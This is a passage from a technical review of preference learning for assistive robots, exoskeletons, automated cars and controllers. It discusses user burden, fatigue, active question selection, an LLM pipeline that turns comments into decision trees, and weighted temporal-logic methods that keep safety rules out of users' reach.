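The last two rows have almost the same number of comparisons, but one session took more than twice as long as the other. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much of this is due to disability. For example, a three-second vibration is quicker to judge than a robot moving round a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues used software that picked the most informative pairs, which can reduce the number of comparisons needed but doesn't make each one quicker to answer.

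### Ten people with paralysis, three ways of asking

Shankar and colleagues recruited 10 adults, aged 45 on average, with partial or complete paralysis that affected their arms and daily lives. The participants scored 48.1 out of 91 on a standard measure of physical independence and 33.9 out of 35 on its cognitive counterpart. The videos showed a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, fetching objects in a kitchen for the user. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep.

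Each participant gave preferences in three ways, in varying order:

| Method | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for the robot's behaviour in seven parts of the task | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Free comments | Watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s on average |
| Pairwise comparisons | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour, for every possible pair | About 41 of 153 done after 30 min |

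The researchers stopped the comparisons at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At 41 comparisons in that time, each took about 44 seconds. Comparing all 153 possible pairs at that pace would take 112 minutes, and tired people would probably slow down. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so 18 options give 153 pairs (18 × 17 / 2) and 36 would give 630.

The number completed had a spread of only 2 around the average of 41, although the participants' impairments differed widely. The length of the videos probably affected the pace more than the difficulty of answering did. If so, shorter videos would have reduced the time considerably.

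Participants rated commenting as less of a burden than pairwise comparison on all six NASA-TLX scales. The abstract calls the reduction significant, but the results section gives means and standard errors, with no statistical test. The difference between commenting and the questionnaire was much smaller. The questionnaire took two minutes less, but participants found it more demanding mentally and physically, and felt that they had performed worse.

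Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who commented straight after the pairwise comparisons and was already exhausted. Without that person, both averages were lower for comments. The explanation is plausible, but leaving out one person in ten after seeing the results makes the ranking of these two methods uncertain. This case also shows that fatigue from one method can affect the ratings of the next.

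Shankar and colleagues prefer comments partly because someone has to write a new questionnaire for every new robot ability. That work falls mostly on the designer. For a robot with three adjustable behaviours, the study gives a user little reason to avoid the questionnaire.

### From a comment to a decision tree

Shankar and colleagues use a large language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn a comment such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into settings. The model receives the comment, a description of the user's condition and equipment, a list of the task's phases, and the permitted levels of each behaviour, such as low, medium and high speed.

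For each phase, the model sorts this information into categories from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard therapists use to describe how a person's abilities, habits and surroundings affect daily life. It then writes a preference with a reason. For the comment above, this might be "medium speed by default, but low speed when approaching the user, because fast approaches frighten her". In pilot tests, translating comments directly into rules produced severe logical errors.

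The language model then turns the preferences into decision trees, one for each behaviour. The tree for speed, for example, could set the speed to low if the robot is approaching the user and to medium if it isn't. Ordinary software can follow these trees while the robot is working, so the language model doesn't control the robot directly. The same situation always leads to the same setting, and a therapist can inspect the rules in advance.

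Because a language model can give different results each time, the software repeats the whole process 10 times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores each set of trees. The researchers chose a model from another company because models tend to favour their own output. GPT-5.1 checks that every question concerns one observable condition, that yes and no lead to distinct branches, and that every path ends in a permitted setting. Each tree gets 1 to 5 points on each criterion, so three trees can get at most 45. The software picks the set with the highest score, or the earliest if there is a tie. If no set gets a perfect score, the software flags the result for human review.

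### What the safety checks covered

The judge is instructed to ignore clinical logic. If the speed tree's answers were swapped, the robot would move at high speed when approaching the user and at low speed otherwise. The tree would still deserve full marks because it would have one clear question, two branches and two permitted settings, even though it would do the opposite of what the frightened user asked for.

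Making 10 versions doesn't solve this problem either. If nine versions contain "low" and one contains "high", the disagreement is a useful warning. But the selection rule compares only the structural scores, and if all 10 versions have perfect scores, it picks the first one.

Shankar and colleagues tested the judge on 360 faulty trees, made by inserting structural errors into sound ones. The judge scored them with 96.94% accuracy. This is good evidence that it can find structural errors, but it doesn't show whether the judge can detect reversed preferences.

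In the study, two experts checked meaning by tracing all 42 preferences that the model had written down, and they found that the trees reproduced every one correctly. The paper says this proves the translation safe, but if errors are independent, 42 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level. The check also started from the model's written preferences, so it couldn't detect whether the model had misunderstood the original comment.

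Three occupational therapists checked the reasoning and the final rules. According to the paper, their ratings confirmed that the rules matched what users had asked for and posed no physical or practical risks. Its 90% figure for safety is the share of ratings on which all three therapists were within one point of each other, so it measures agreement and could be just as high if they had all considered the rules dangerous. Their reservations included some misused clinical terms and the lack of any adjustment as a user gets used to the robot.

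The participants liked the rules generated from their comments and said they would be willing to use the robot. But they had seen only videos of it working with default settings while a person controlled the arm remotely, and no robot carried out the personalised rules. Watching videos also spared participants the unpleasantness of having a machine come too close, which is part of the burden. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people gave similar feedback on videos and real robots when the task was simple. This supports using videos to learn preferences more than it supports using them to test safety.

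Physical safety in this design depends on the robot's movement limits and collision protection, which the language model can't change. The trees only choose among permitted levels. A reversed rule could frighten the user, and it could also injure her if engineers have not made every permitted combination of speed and distance safe. The study did not test this.

The study also didn't test whether comments lead to better settings than the other methods. The pairwise comparisons were incomplete, and the researchers explicitly don't claim that their rules are better. The shortest comment was four words long, too short to specify speed, announcements and distance for every phase of a task, so the software had to fill in the rest from defaults and the user's background. Comments save effort partly because the software guesses more of the settings.

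The pairwise baseline was also unusually demanding. Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair because preferences can be circular or depend on combinations. For example, a user may like a fast robot and a silent robot but be startled by one that is both. Methods that infer the answers to some comparisons need far fewer questions. Shankar and colleagues assert that even these methods would be too tiring for people with severe impairments, but they report no test of this. At 44 seconds each, eight well-chosen comparisons would take slightly less time than the comments did.

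### Asking for the same preference in four ways

People's answers can depend on how someone asks. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, recruited 100 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to plan a route for a robot on a grid. The robot had to balance a short distance, low risk and the number of packages it collected. Each participant expressed preferences in four ways:

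- entering percentages for the three goals that added up to 100
- rating the goals on a Likert scale, a row of ordered answers
- comparing the names of the goals in pairs
- comparing pairs of routes, each of which was the best for one goal

The researchers converted each set of answers into weights and combined them into a range for each goal. For example, if the four methods gave risk a weight of 20%, 30%, 35% and 50%, the range would be 20 to 50%. The planner then looked for routes that suited the whole range. The extra questions help show how uncertain a preference is, which a single method might not reveal.

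The paper reports no completion times or workload ratings for the four methods, so it doesn't show which took the least effort. The satisfaction ratings are for the resulting routes. Participants chose a route based on their preferences over an arbitrary one 63% of the time, and rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. Since the preference-based routes combined answers from all four methods, these results don't show which method worked best or whether one would have been enough.

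The researchers also showed participants a plan with several permitted routes next to a plan with one. Participants found the plan with more routes more informative 71% of the time, but they didn't significantly prefer it overall. Extra information takes effort to understand. Risk was part of this planner's objective, so a participant who gave risk a very low weight could get a riskier route.

### Fatigue and the quality of answers

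Fatigue affects study designs before any participant drops out. *Toward Context-Aware Exoskeleton Assistance* (2025), which tested a back-support exoskeleton on 12 people, reduced its lifting conditions from 12 to eight and added rests of at least three minutes. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (2025) used a method based on simple forced choices because lifting is mentally and physically demanding. In driving research, Karagulle and colleagues thought the 50 pairs they showed each participant might be overwhelming.

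Direct evidence that workload rises over time is weaker. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who operated a robot remotely reported about 15% more mental demand in the second session than in the first (p = 0.037). The researchers tested six workload scales against three factors, and one result like this among 18 tests could easily arise by chance. Operating a robot also differs from answering questions about it.

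A decline in answer quality would mean that users have to give more answers to provide the same information. Suppose a fresh user answers in line with her real preference 90% of the time, and a tired user 75%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the tired user's noise unit is twice as large. By the standard measure of information, it takes nearly three of her answers to replace one from the fresh user. If the software still uses the 90% figure, it will also overstate the certainty of its estimate of her preferences.

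To detect such a decline, researchers would need to repeat questions both early and late in a session. The recent studies checked consistency in other ways. Zhang and colleagues repeated one comparison with the options swapped, but only after all 40 training questions. Ramella and colleagues tested people's preferred setting after a rest, against versions with a peak torque 2 newton-metres higher or lower. The whole range was only 3 newton-metres wide, so this tested only large differences. Baek and colleagues asked people to answer again whenever a comparison contradicted their labels, and kept only the final answers. This gives the model cleaner data but removes the evidence of how often people made mistakes.

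Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each comparison, and gave uncertain answers less weight. This could reduce the influence of guesses people make when tired, but it also raises the number of answers from 40 to 80. The weighting fails if a careless user keeps pressing "very sure", because the model then gives those guesses almost full weight. The researchers acknowledge that they don't model fatigue or careless answers.

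Fatigue can also change what the user wants. In a second experiment by Baek and colleagues, six people lifted weights with an elbow exoskeleton, sometimes after up to 30 unassisted curls meant to tire them. After the most curls, they tended to prefer stronger and earlier assistance. The unassisted curls always came later in the session, so the order of the tests might explain part of the shift. But if the effect is real, a long session could produce a setting that suits the user when she is exhausted but gives her too much help once she has rested.

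Unpleasant trials may have a similar effect. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong assistance at the wrong moment in the ankle experiment made people wary of strong assistance in general. Designers can prevent some bad experiences by narrowing the range of settings, as Ramella and colleagues did to keep every trial comfortable, but the user's favourite may then lie outside the range. In their study, hip-extension assistance could peak between 10 and 20% of the way through a stride. The settings people preferred averaged 10.9%, so close to the lower limit that some of them might have preferred an even earlier peak.

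## How many questions to ask, and how often

A designer has to decide how many questions to ask and when to ask them. For example, a designer could ask a passenger for 60 comparisons in the hour before her first ride, or for one a week for 60 weeks. With the first schedule, the car would fit her well at the start but perhaps badly a year later. With the second, it would drive for months on a rough guess of her preferences.

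### The smallest number that could work

Information theory gives a rough minimum for the total number of questions. An error-free comparison at best halves the list of candidate settings, which supplies one bit of information. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely settings takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the software needs at least 10 comparisons.

Mistakes raise that number steeply. If each answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

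1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For two settings that differ by one noise unit, the Bradley–Terry model gives p = 73%, so each answer carries about 0.16 bit. At that rate, getting 9.97 bits takes about 62 answers. The last column of the table assumes 44 seconds per comparison, the pace in the study of people with paralysis.

| Answers that are right | Information per answer | Answers for 1,000 settings | Time |
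|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 10 | 7 min |
| 95% | 0.71 bit | 14 | 10 min |
| 90% | 0.53 bit | 19 | 14 min |
| 73% | 0.16 bit | 62 | 45 min |
| 60% | 0.03 bit | 343 | 4 h 12 min |

The number of settings matters much less than the reliability of the answers. Going from 1,000 settings to 2,000 adds only one bit to the information needed to identify the right one, which takes one more perfect answer or about six more answers that are correct 73% of the time.

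The figure of 62 answers is only a rough lower limit, because it assumes that every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, and often no such question exists. Towards the end, the candidates also become more alike, so the user makes more mistakes just when the search depends on fine distinctions. But few users need the single best setting. If any of the best 10 would do, 6.6 bits are enough, or about 42 answers if 73% are correct. An initial questionnaire can also reduce the number of answers needed by indicating which settings are more likely to suit the user.

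### Choosing the next question

Randomly chosen questions fall far short of this limit, since the software could have predicted many of the answers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes software that chooses its own questions. It keeps a collection of possible weightings of a driver's aims and looks for the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of them. Each question compares two trajectories that the software generates and that the car could actually drive. In simulated driving, the software learned the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

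A question can score well on this measure and still be impossible to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. The measure leads the robot to ask whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because the answer would halve the range, but nobody can feel the difference. The paper also proves that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually failed to find that solution.

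Their remedy is to maximise information gain, which is the difference between two uncertainties:

gain = (uncertainty about the answer now) − (average uncertainty if the user's utility were known).

Suppose a passenger is equally likely to prefer gentle or firm braking. If a question compares two nearly identical stops, either kind of passenger would choose at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If it compares a clearly gentle stop with a clearly firm one, each kind of passenger might choose their preferred stop 95% of the time. The first term is still 1 bit, but the second falls to 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bit. The volume measure gives both questions the same score.

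Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions of each type in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the software had learned from those questions.

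The same calculation supplies a rule for when to stop. The designer sets a minimum number of bits that each question must be expected to provide, and the software stops when no remaining question exceeds its minimum. To set these minimums, the designer has to judge how much information justifies a minute of a tired person's time. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the rule stops at the right moment under their model, but they tested it only on simulated users.

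Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, add that options can also be too different. Their model assumes that people answer less reliably about options far from their ideal, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model a bigger difference in utility always makes the answer more reliable. For example, a passenger who likes 2 m/s² may have no firm view on whether 6 m/s² is worse than 0.3 m/s². Under their model, the best pair lies on either side of the current estimate of the person's ideal, at a moderate distance and in the direction where the estimate is least certain. When they chose questions this way to tune the controller of a simulated mobile robot, the tracking error was lower than with random questions.

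Informative questions can discourage users. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain favours options that the current estimate ranks about equally. As the estimate improves, the options therefore keep differing in ways the user cares little about, and she sees no sign that the robot is learning. She also has to wait while the software computes the next question. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) describes choosing several questions at once, which shortens the wait but may take more questions, since each batch is chosen before any of its questions are answered.

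### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Software can ask fewer questions if it first estimates the user's preferences from another kind of feedback. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, begin with demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug may keep the mug carefully away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from herself. An earlier method detects from the demonstrations which aims she neglected. The software then keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant objects such as an apple have almost no effect on her preferences. It chooses questions by information gain, so it asks mostly about distance to people. It can also tell the user what it is unsure of, so she knows what to look for.

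In simulations, the corrected starting point improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10, compared with ordinary active learning. In a study with 12 people, both the starting point and the explanation significantly improved the result after 10 questions, but only the explanation lowered the reported workload. The researchers gave the software the correct list of neglected aims, so the study left out the errors it would make in finding them. In the simulations, when only one aim was missing, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because people who attend to one aim reveal nothing about how to balance it against the others.

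Participants watched these options in a simulator because carrying out arbitrary movements near people is unsafe without a filter, and a filter can leave the software with less information about what to avoid. With a filter, people see only acceptable movements, and Merker and colleagues cite evidence that software trained on such examples overrates the behaviour that people would reject. The same problem applies to most of the machines discussed here.

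### Forty comparisons in place of 300

Actively choosing which comparisons to ask for can also reduce the number needed to learn a model predictive controller's objective. In the experiment with three objects joined by springs, Krupa and colleagues needed hundreds of comparisons before the learned controller outperformed the controllers that had produced the training data. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) started with 20 random comparisons on the same system and then chose 20 more in one of two ways.

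The first method picks from a pool of 280 trajectory pairs, scoring each pair by its uncertainty multiplied by its diversity. Uncertainty is 0.5 − |P − 0.5|, where P is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first trajectory, so it is largest when P is 0.5. Diversity is the pair's distance from the pairs already used plus the distance between its own two trajectories. Without that second distance, two almost identical trajectories would look very informative, which is the same problem that Bıyık and colleagues found.

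The second method makes new pairs by picking a starting state unlike the earlier ones and running both the newest learned controller and an older one from there. It then collects a preference between the two runs. The table compares the results from 200 starting states with a controller trained on the original 20 pairs and the whole pool.

| Training data | Comparisons | Average settling time | Longest settling time |
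|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 300 | 8.86 steps | 17 steps |
| Chosen from the pool | 40 | 8.48 steps | 13 steps |
| Newly made pairs | 40 | 9.55 steps | 19 steps |

The formula that ranks trajectories by settling time again stood in for the user. It ranked the first 40-comparison controller's trajectory above the 300-comparison controller's for 101 of the 200 starting states. The second 40-comparison controller's trajectory ranked above the 300-comparison controller's for 98, so all three controllers were about equally good.

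The 87% saving is impressive, but it doesn't count every judgement a person would have to make. In each round, the software trained two versions of the objective and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that a human would have to make this choice in practice, which adds 20 judgements for a total of 60. The formula's answers were also always right, whereas an answer that is right 73% of the time carries about a sixth as much information. With real people, the proportional saving might be similar, but the number of judgements would probably be larger.

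The second method would also feel different to the user on a real machine, because every question includes the newest controller. She could notice progress, but she would have to try a controller that nobody has tried before, and if the machine were an exoskeleton, she would be wearing it at the time.

### Four ways to time the feedback

The methods so far reduce the total. Timing is a separate choice, and the main options differ in what they demand of the user.

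| Timing | What the user does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One survey at the start | Fills in a form before first use | She judges behaviour she hasn't felt, and the setting never changes |
| Rounds of trials | Tries and compares settings in a session | The setting can go out of date between sessions |
| Objections only | Speaks up when something bothers her | Silence is hard to interpret |
| Continuous feedback | Answers again and again during use | She can't stop paying attention, and the setting keeps moving |

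A survey takes the least time. Shankar and colleagues' questionnaire took about four minutes. A round of trials takes longer, but the user judges something she has experienced.

Feedback by objection asks little of users, because a satisfied user does nothing. Xie and colleagues' robot learns from corrections of this kind, and under their assumptions the number it needs has an upper bound. But the software also has to interpret silence, and it can underestimate dissatisfaction if a user complains less often than it assumes. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the passenger dislikes the braking, and assumes that she complains about 30% of the stops she dislikes and none of the others. After ten silent stops, the probability that she dislikes the braking falls to 3%. If she actually complains about only 5% of the stops she dislikes, the correct figure is 37%.

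The machine can also choose when to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a threshold determines when a car on a simulated motorway asks for a preference. The researchers varied this threshold and plotted the number of questions against driving performance, so a designer could pick a point on the curve. However, a neural network stood in for the human expert, so the curve shows how extra questions affect driving performance but not how much they burden a person, who could get tired or annoyed.

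### Steering a running system with yes or no

Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, take continuous feedback to its limit, with one comparison at every step. Their controller adds a small random nudge to its input, lets the system respond, and asks whether the user prefers the present moment to the previous one. It then updates the input by

u(next) = u + (η/2δ) · s · v.

Here u is the input without the nudge, v is a random direction of length 1, δ is the size of the nudge and η sets the step size. The answer s is +1 if the user prefers the present and −1 if she doesn't.

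One of the paper's simulations uses η = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. With these values, a random nudge might raise a heater's setting from 20 °C to 20.5 °C. If the occupant prefers the room at the new setting, the underlying setting moves to 20.1 °C, and if not, to 19.9 °C. A single answer may be wrong, but on average the steps lead towards what she likes. The controller needs no model of the room or of her utility.

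The stability result assumes that the system is already stable, meaning that it approaches a steady state exponentially fast under a constant input. Each answer changes the setting by a limited amount, which keeps the system from becoming unstable. Wang and colleagues show that a measure of the expected distance from the steady state stays below a term proportional to μᵏ plus a constant, where k is the number of steps and μ depends on how fast the system settles.

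This bound is useful only if μ is below 1, which is a stricter condition than ordinary stability. For a simple room, μ = 2r², where r is the fraction of the temperature gap that remains after one step. Suppose the room closes 10% of the gap every 5 minutes. If the software asks a question every 5 minutes, r is 0.9 and μ is 1.62, so the bound guarantees nothing. If it asks every 20 minutes, r is 0.66 and μ is 0.86. A slow system therefore limits how often the software can usefully ask, even if the user is willing to answer more often.

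Under stronger assumptions, the paper also proves that the input approaches the user's optimum to within an error that is larger when the nudges are larger or the system is slower. The answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the utility must be smooth and strongly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point (here a lower score is better). The proof also requires a limit on how steep the utility gets. A strongly convex function grows steeper without end, so both conditions can hold only over a limited range of inputs, and the update rule does not ensure that the input stays within such a range.

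Wang and colleagues simulated a building and generated the occupant's answers from a standard formula for thermal discomfort, so no people took part in the tests. The formula is not convex, so the proof does not cover this test, but with careful tuning the average temperature still came close to the optimum. In another simulation, a slower system overshot further.

The burden on the user would be heavy. Moving the heater setting by 4 °C in steps of 0.1 °C takes 40 answers if every step goes the right way, and about 87 if only 73% do. At one question every 20 minutes, 87 answers would take 29 hours. Larger steps would be quicker but would make the temperature fluctuate more.

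Stability is also a weaker guarantee than safety. The optimisation problem contains no safety constraint, and the stability bound applies to an average. The bound rules out a temperature that climbs for ever, but it doesn't keep the temperature below a chosen limit. That hardly matters in an office, but an exoskeleton's torque could stay bounded and still injure the wearer, so a designer would need a safety filter between this controller and the motor.

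### Preferences that change with the situation

Some apparent changes in preference are due to changes in situation. A wearer may want one kind of help when strolling and another when hurrying. A single setting for all walking speeds ignores this difference, but learning a separate one for each speed multiplies the burden on the wearer.

Baek and colleagues used their ankle and elbow data to test a compromise. Their model extends the Gaussian process so that utility depends on the exoskeleton's setting and the operating condition, such as walking speed. Answers from one condition influence the estimates for another, and this influence weakens as the conditions get further apart. With the length scale from their simulations, the correlation between a setting's utilities at two speeds is 0.61 for neighbouring speeds, such as 1.00 and 1.25 m/s, and 0.14 for 1.00 and 1.50 m/s.

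They compared this shared model with separate models for each condition and with a pooled model that ignores the condition. Each model received feedback on only five settings per condition. The table shows how well each model's estimates for a person correlated with a reference fitted to all of that person's answers.

| Model | Ankle (3 walking speeds) | Elbow (5 combinations of load and prior exercise) |
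|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.720 | 0.526 |
| Separate | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Pooled | 0.644 | 0.392 |

To match the shared model, the separate models would have needed about 7.9 settings per condition on the ankle and 6.0 on the elbow. Over three walking speeds, the wearer would try 15 settings with the shared model instead of about 24 with separate models. With full data from the other conditions and five new settings in the current one, the correlations rose to 0.780 and 0.601.

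Sharing helps most when data are scarce. With 20 settings per condition, its advantage over separate models shrank to 0.015 on the ankle and became a small disadvantage on the elbow. In simulations, the shared model's average correlation with the true utility was 0.122 higher than that of separate models when preferences changed smoothly between conditions, but 0.123 lower when preferences in different conditions were unrelated. The human data looked more like the smooth case, since in both experiments a person's preferences tended to be more alike in nearby conditions.

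The reference in the table is an estimate from separate models. Predicting answers that were not used to fit the models is a more independent test, and it showed only small gains. Each answer could be "this one", "the other one" or "no difference", so a blind guess gives the true answer a probability of 33%. On the ankle, the shared model gave the true answer a geometric mean probability of 44%, against 43% for separate models. On the elbow, the shared model's figure was 37%, slightly lower than the pooled model's. Baek and colleagues did the whole comparison afterwards on recorded answers, and nobody walked with a setting that the shared model had chosen, so the saving of nine trials is a prediction that has not been tested in use.

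### Stale answers and restless controllers

Preferences can also change when the situation stays the same. Baek and colleagues cite reports that the assistance people prefer from an exoskeleton can change as they get used to it. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models a driver who can switch between several sets of weights for aims such as speed and distance to other cars. Its experiments with changing preferences used a driving simulation.

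A simpler remedy is to give old answers less weight, so that the amount of information the software retains depends on how often it asks. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every past answer by 0.9 each week. If the user gives one answer a week, the total weight levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 answers. At 73% reliability, ten answers carry about 1.6 bits, enough to tell three settings apart. To maintain a weight of 62 answers, the user would have to answer about six questions a week for as long as they used the machine. With a factor of 0.98, one answer a week maintains a weight of 50, but an answer from eight months ago still counts half as much as a new one.

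Measurements can replace some questions to the user. Some automated insulin systems adapt their dosing every day from glucose readings without asking the user anything. Comfort has no such sensor, so users have to be asked about it.

Preferences differ between walking speeds and seem to shift with fatigue and experience, which is a reason to ask again. The evidence against asking often comes mainly from long single sessions, such as the one that Shankar and colleagues stopped after 30 minutes. A weekly question may be no burden, or people may switch it off after a month. None of these user studies gave people the same questions at different intervals, so they don't show whether a daily, weekly or yearly question works best. The closest experiment, the one with the adjustable threshold, used a neural network in place of a person.

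Frequent updates also burden the user, even if she is happy to answer questions, because they change behaviour she has learned to expect. A passenger used to a car that starts braking 45 metres before the line may be alarmed when it waits until 32 metres. If the setting changes every day, she may never get used to it, and her answers will partly reflect surprise.

Each update also puts a slightly different controller into use. If only the weights in the objective have changed and the stop line is a hard constraint, the original safety argument still applies, however often the software updates. If the update also changes the safety margin, someone has to check again that the margin covers the errors in the model. A designer who wants weekly updates would then need either a weekly check or a proof that holds for every margin the software might set.

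## Personal preferences inside fixed safety rules

A single proof can cover every update if engineers fix the safety rule so that users' answers cannot change it. Users choose only among behaviours that obey the rule, and no set of answers can teach the software to prefer a behaviour that breaks it.

Karagulle and colleagues designed their driving study around this idea. Their example is the rolling stop, which Tesla once offered as an option. They accept that some drivers prefer it, but hold that an automated car should always stop completely. A passenger can still influence how the car approaches a stop sign and where it stops.

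### Turning a traffic rule into a score

The researchers write their rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for measurements that change over time. A signal is a record of such measurements, such as a car's speed every tenth of a second. An STL formula combines simple comparisons, such as "the speed is at most 8 m/s", with words like "and", "always" and "eventually".

STL also gives each signal a score called robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) introduced a version in which positive weights multiply the parts of the score. In the table, A and B are the scores of two parts of a rule.

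| Part of the rule | Robustness | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| x is at least c | x − c | x − c |
| not A | −A | −A |
| A and B | the smaller of A and B | the smaller of w₁A and w₂B |
| A or B | the larger of A and B | the larger of w₁A and w₂B |
| always A | the lowest A at any moment | the lowest, with a weight for each moment |
| eventually A | the highest A at any moment | the highest, with a weight for each moment |

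Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing. The rule is that the car must always stay at least 2 metres from her and always drive at 8 m/s or less. Here are three short rides, each measured at three moments:

| Ride | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Smallest distance margin | Smallest speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 6 | 7, 7, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6, 3, 1.5 | 5, 4, 3 | −0.5 | 3 |

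Rides A and B obey the rule. Ride C breaks it, because the car comes within 1.5 metres of the pedestrian. The next table keeps the weight on speed at 1 and changes the weight on distance:

| Weight on distance | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.0005 |

With equal weights, the slower ride B comes first, but with a weight of 0.2 on distance, ride A does because it leaves the pedestrian more room. Lowering the weight makes distance matter more because the score of an "and" rule depends on the smaller number. Few passengers would guess this, so the software infers the weights from comparisons between rides instead of asking for them.

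### Why no weighting can favour a violation

Ride C stays last in every row, and a short argument shows that it must:

1. A single condition scores above zero when it holds with room to spare, and below zero when the signal breaks it.
2. The smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are positive, and the larger is positive if at least one is. "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" therefore preserve the meaning of the sign, and "not" reverses it, as it should.
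3. Multiplying a number by a positive weight can change its size but not its sign.

A ride that breaks the rule therefore has a negative score whatever the weights, so it ranks below every ride with a positive score. This is true no matter what the user answers, how many answers she gives or how often the software updates the weights.

A user who wants a rolling stop therefore cannot have one. Suppose she answers 50 comparisons and, in five of them, prefers a rolling stop to a full stop. No positive weights can reproduce those five answers, so the software looks for weights that reproduce as many of the other 45 as possible.

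The argument doesn't cover scores of exactly zero, which are common at stop signs. A full stop requires a speed of exactly 0, a condition that a car can meet but not exceed, so every full stop would score at most zero and the weights couldn't distinguish one from another. Karagulle and colleagues replace this condition with an indicator that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it moves. A moving car then fails outright, and the other parts of the rule determine how the legal stops rank.

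The argument also depends on using the exact minimum and maximum. One of the two learning methods in the study replaces them with smooth approximations so that an optimiser can follow their slope. The researchers warn that too much smoothing may compromise the guarantee. For ride C, the exact minimum of −0.5 and 3 is −0.5, but an approximation so smooth that it amounts to an average would give 1.25, a positive score for a violation. In the reported experiment, they used very little smoothing.

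### Preferences the weights can't express

The structure that blocks violations also blocks some harmless preferences. If one ride leaves more room than another on every condition at every moment, no positive weights can rank the roomier ride lower. For example, a passenger may prefer to stop half a metre before the line, where she can see the junction, rather than 5 metres before it. If the rule refers only to the line, stopping 5 metres before it always scores higher, all else being equal.

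A designer can avoid this problem by adding a condition that any sensible ride would meet, such as "stop within 20 metres of the line". This condition's score rises as the car gets closer to the line. With weights of 1 on the distance to the line and 0.02 on the new condition, stopping at half a metre scores 0.39 and stopping at 5 metres scores 0.3.

Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) studied this limit in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. In one example, a rule with two conditions can produce at most seven of the 24 possible rankings of four signals. Joining the rule to a copy of itself with "or" leaves its meaning unchanged but adds weights, and the new formula can produce all 24. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help. Two formulas that permit exactly the same driving can therefore differ in how well they fit a user's preferences.

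### Accuracy and the safety test

In the driving study, each of the eight participants compared 50 pairs of trajectories, drawn from 100 simulated trajectories per scenario that all obeyed the rule. Karagulle and colleagues randomly split each person's answers into 35 for training and 15 for testing, ten times over. For each split, the simpler learning method tried 1,000 random sets of weights and chose the one that reproduced the most answers.

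They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, here "first ride preferred" and "second ride preferred". They then tested safety with one participant's stop-sign answers by pairing rides that obeyed the rule with rides that broke it.

| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian | Safe ride preferred, trained on legal rides only | Safe ride preferred, violations added to training |
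|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The methods predicted preferences about equally well. The largest gap, 3 percentage points, is less than half a question in a test of 15, and with eight participants it could easily be due to chance. This is still a good result for weighted logic, because the guarantee didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

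In the safety test, both standard methods did worse than chance when they were trained only on legal rides. One of their six features was the rule's unweighted robustness score, but nothing in the training data showed that its sign mattered. They may have extended a legal preference too far. If someone likes stopping close to the line, a model that continues the trend may score stopping beyond the line even higher.

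Adding 50 pairs with a violation fixed most of the problem, and the support vector machine then made no mistakes on the test pairs. It could still make mistakes on other violations, and the designer has to simulate suitable bad driving beforehand. The 100% for weighted logic follows from the proof, so testing only one participant matters less for that figure than for the others.

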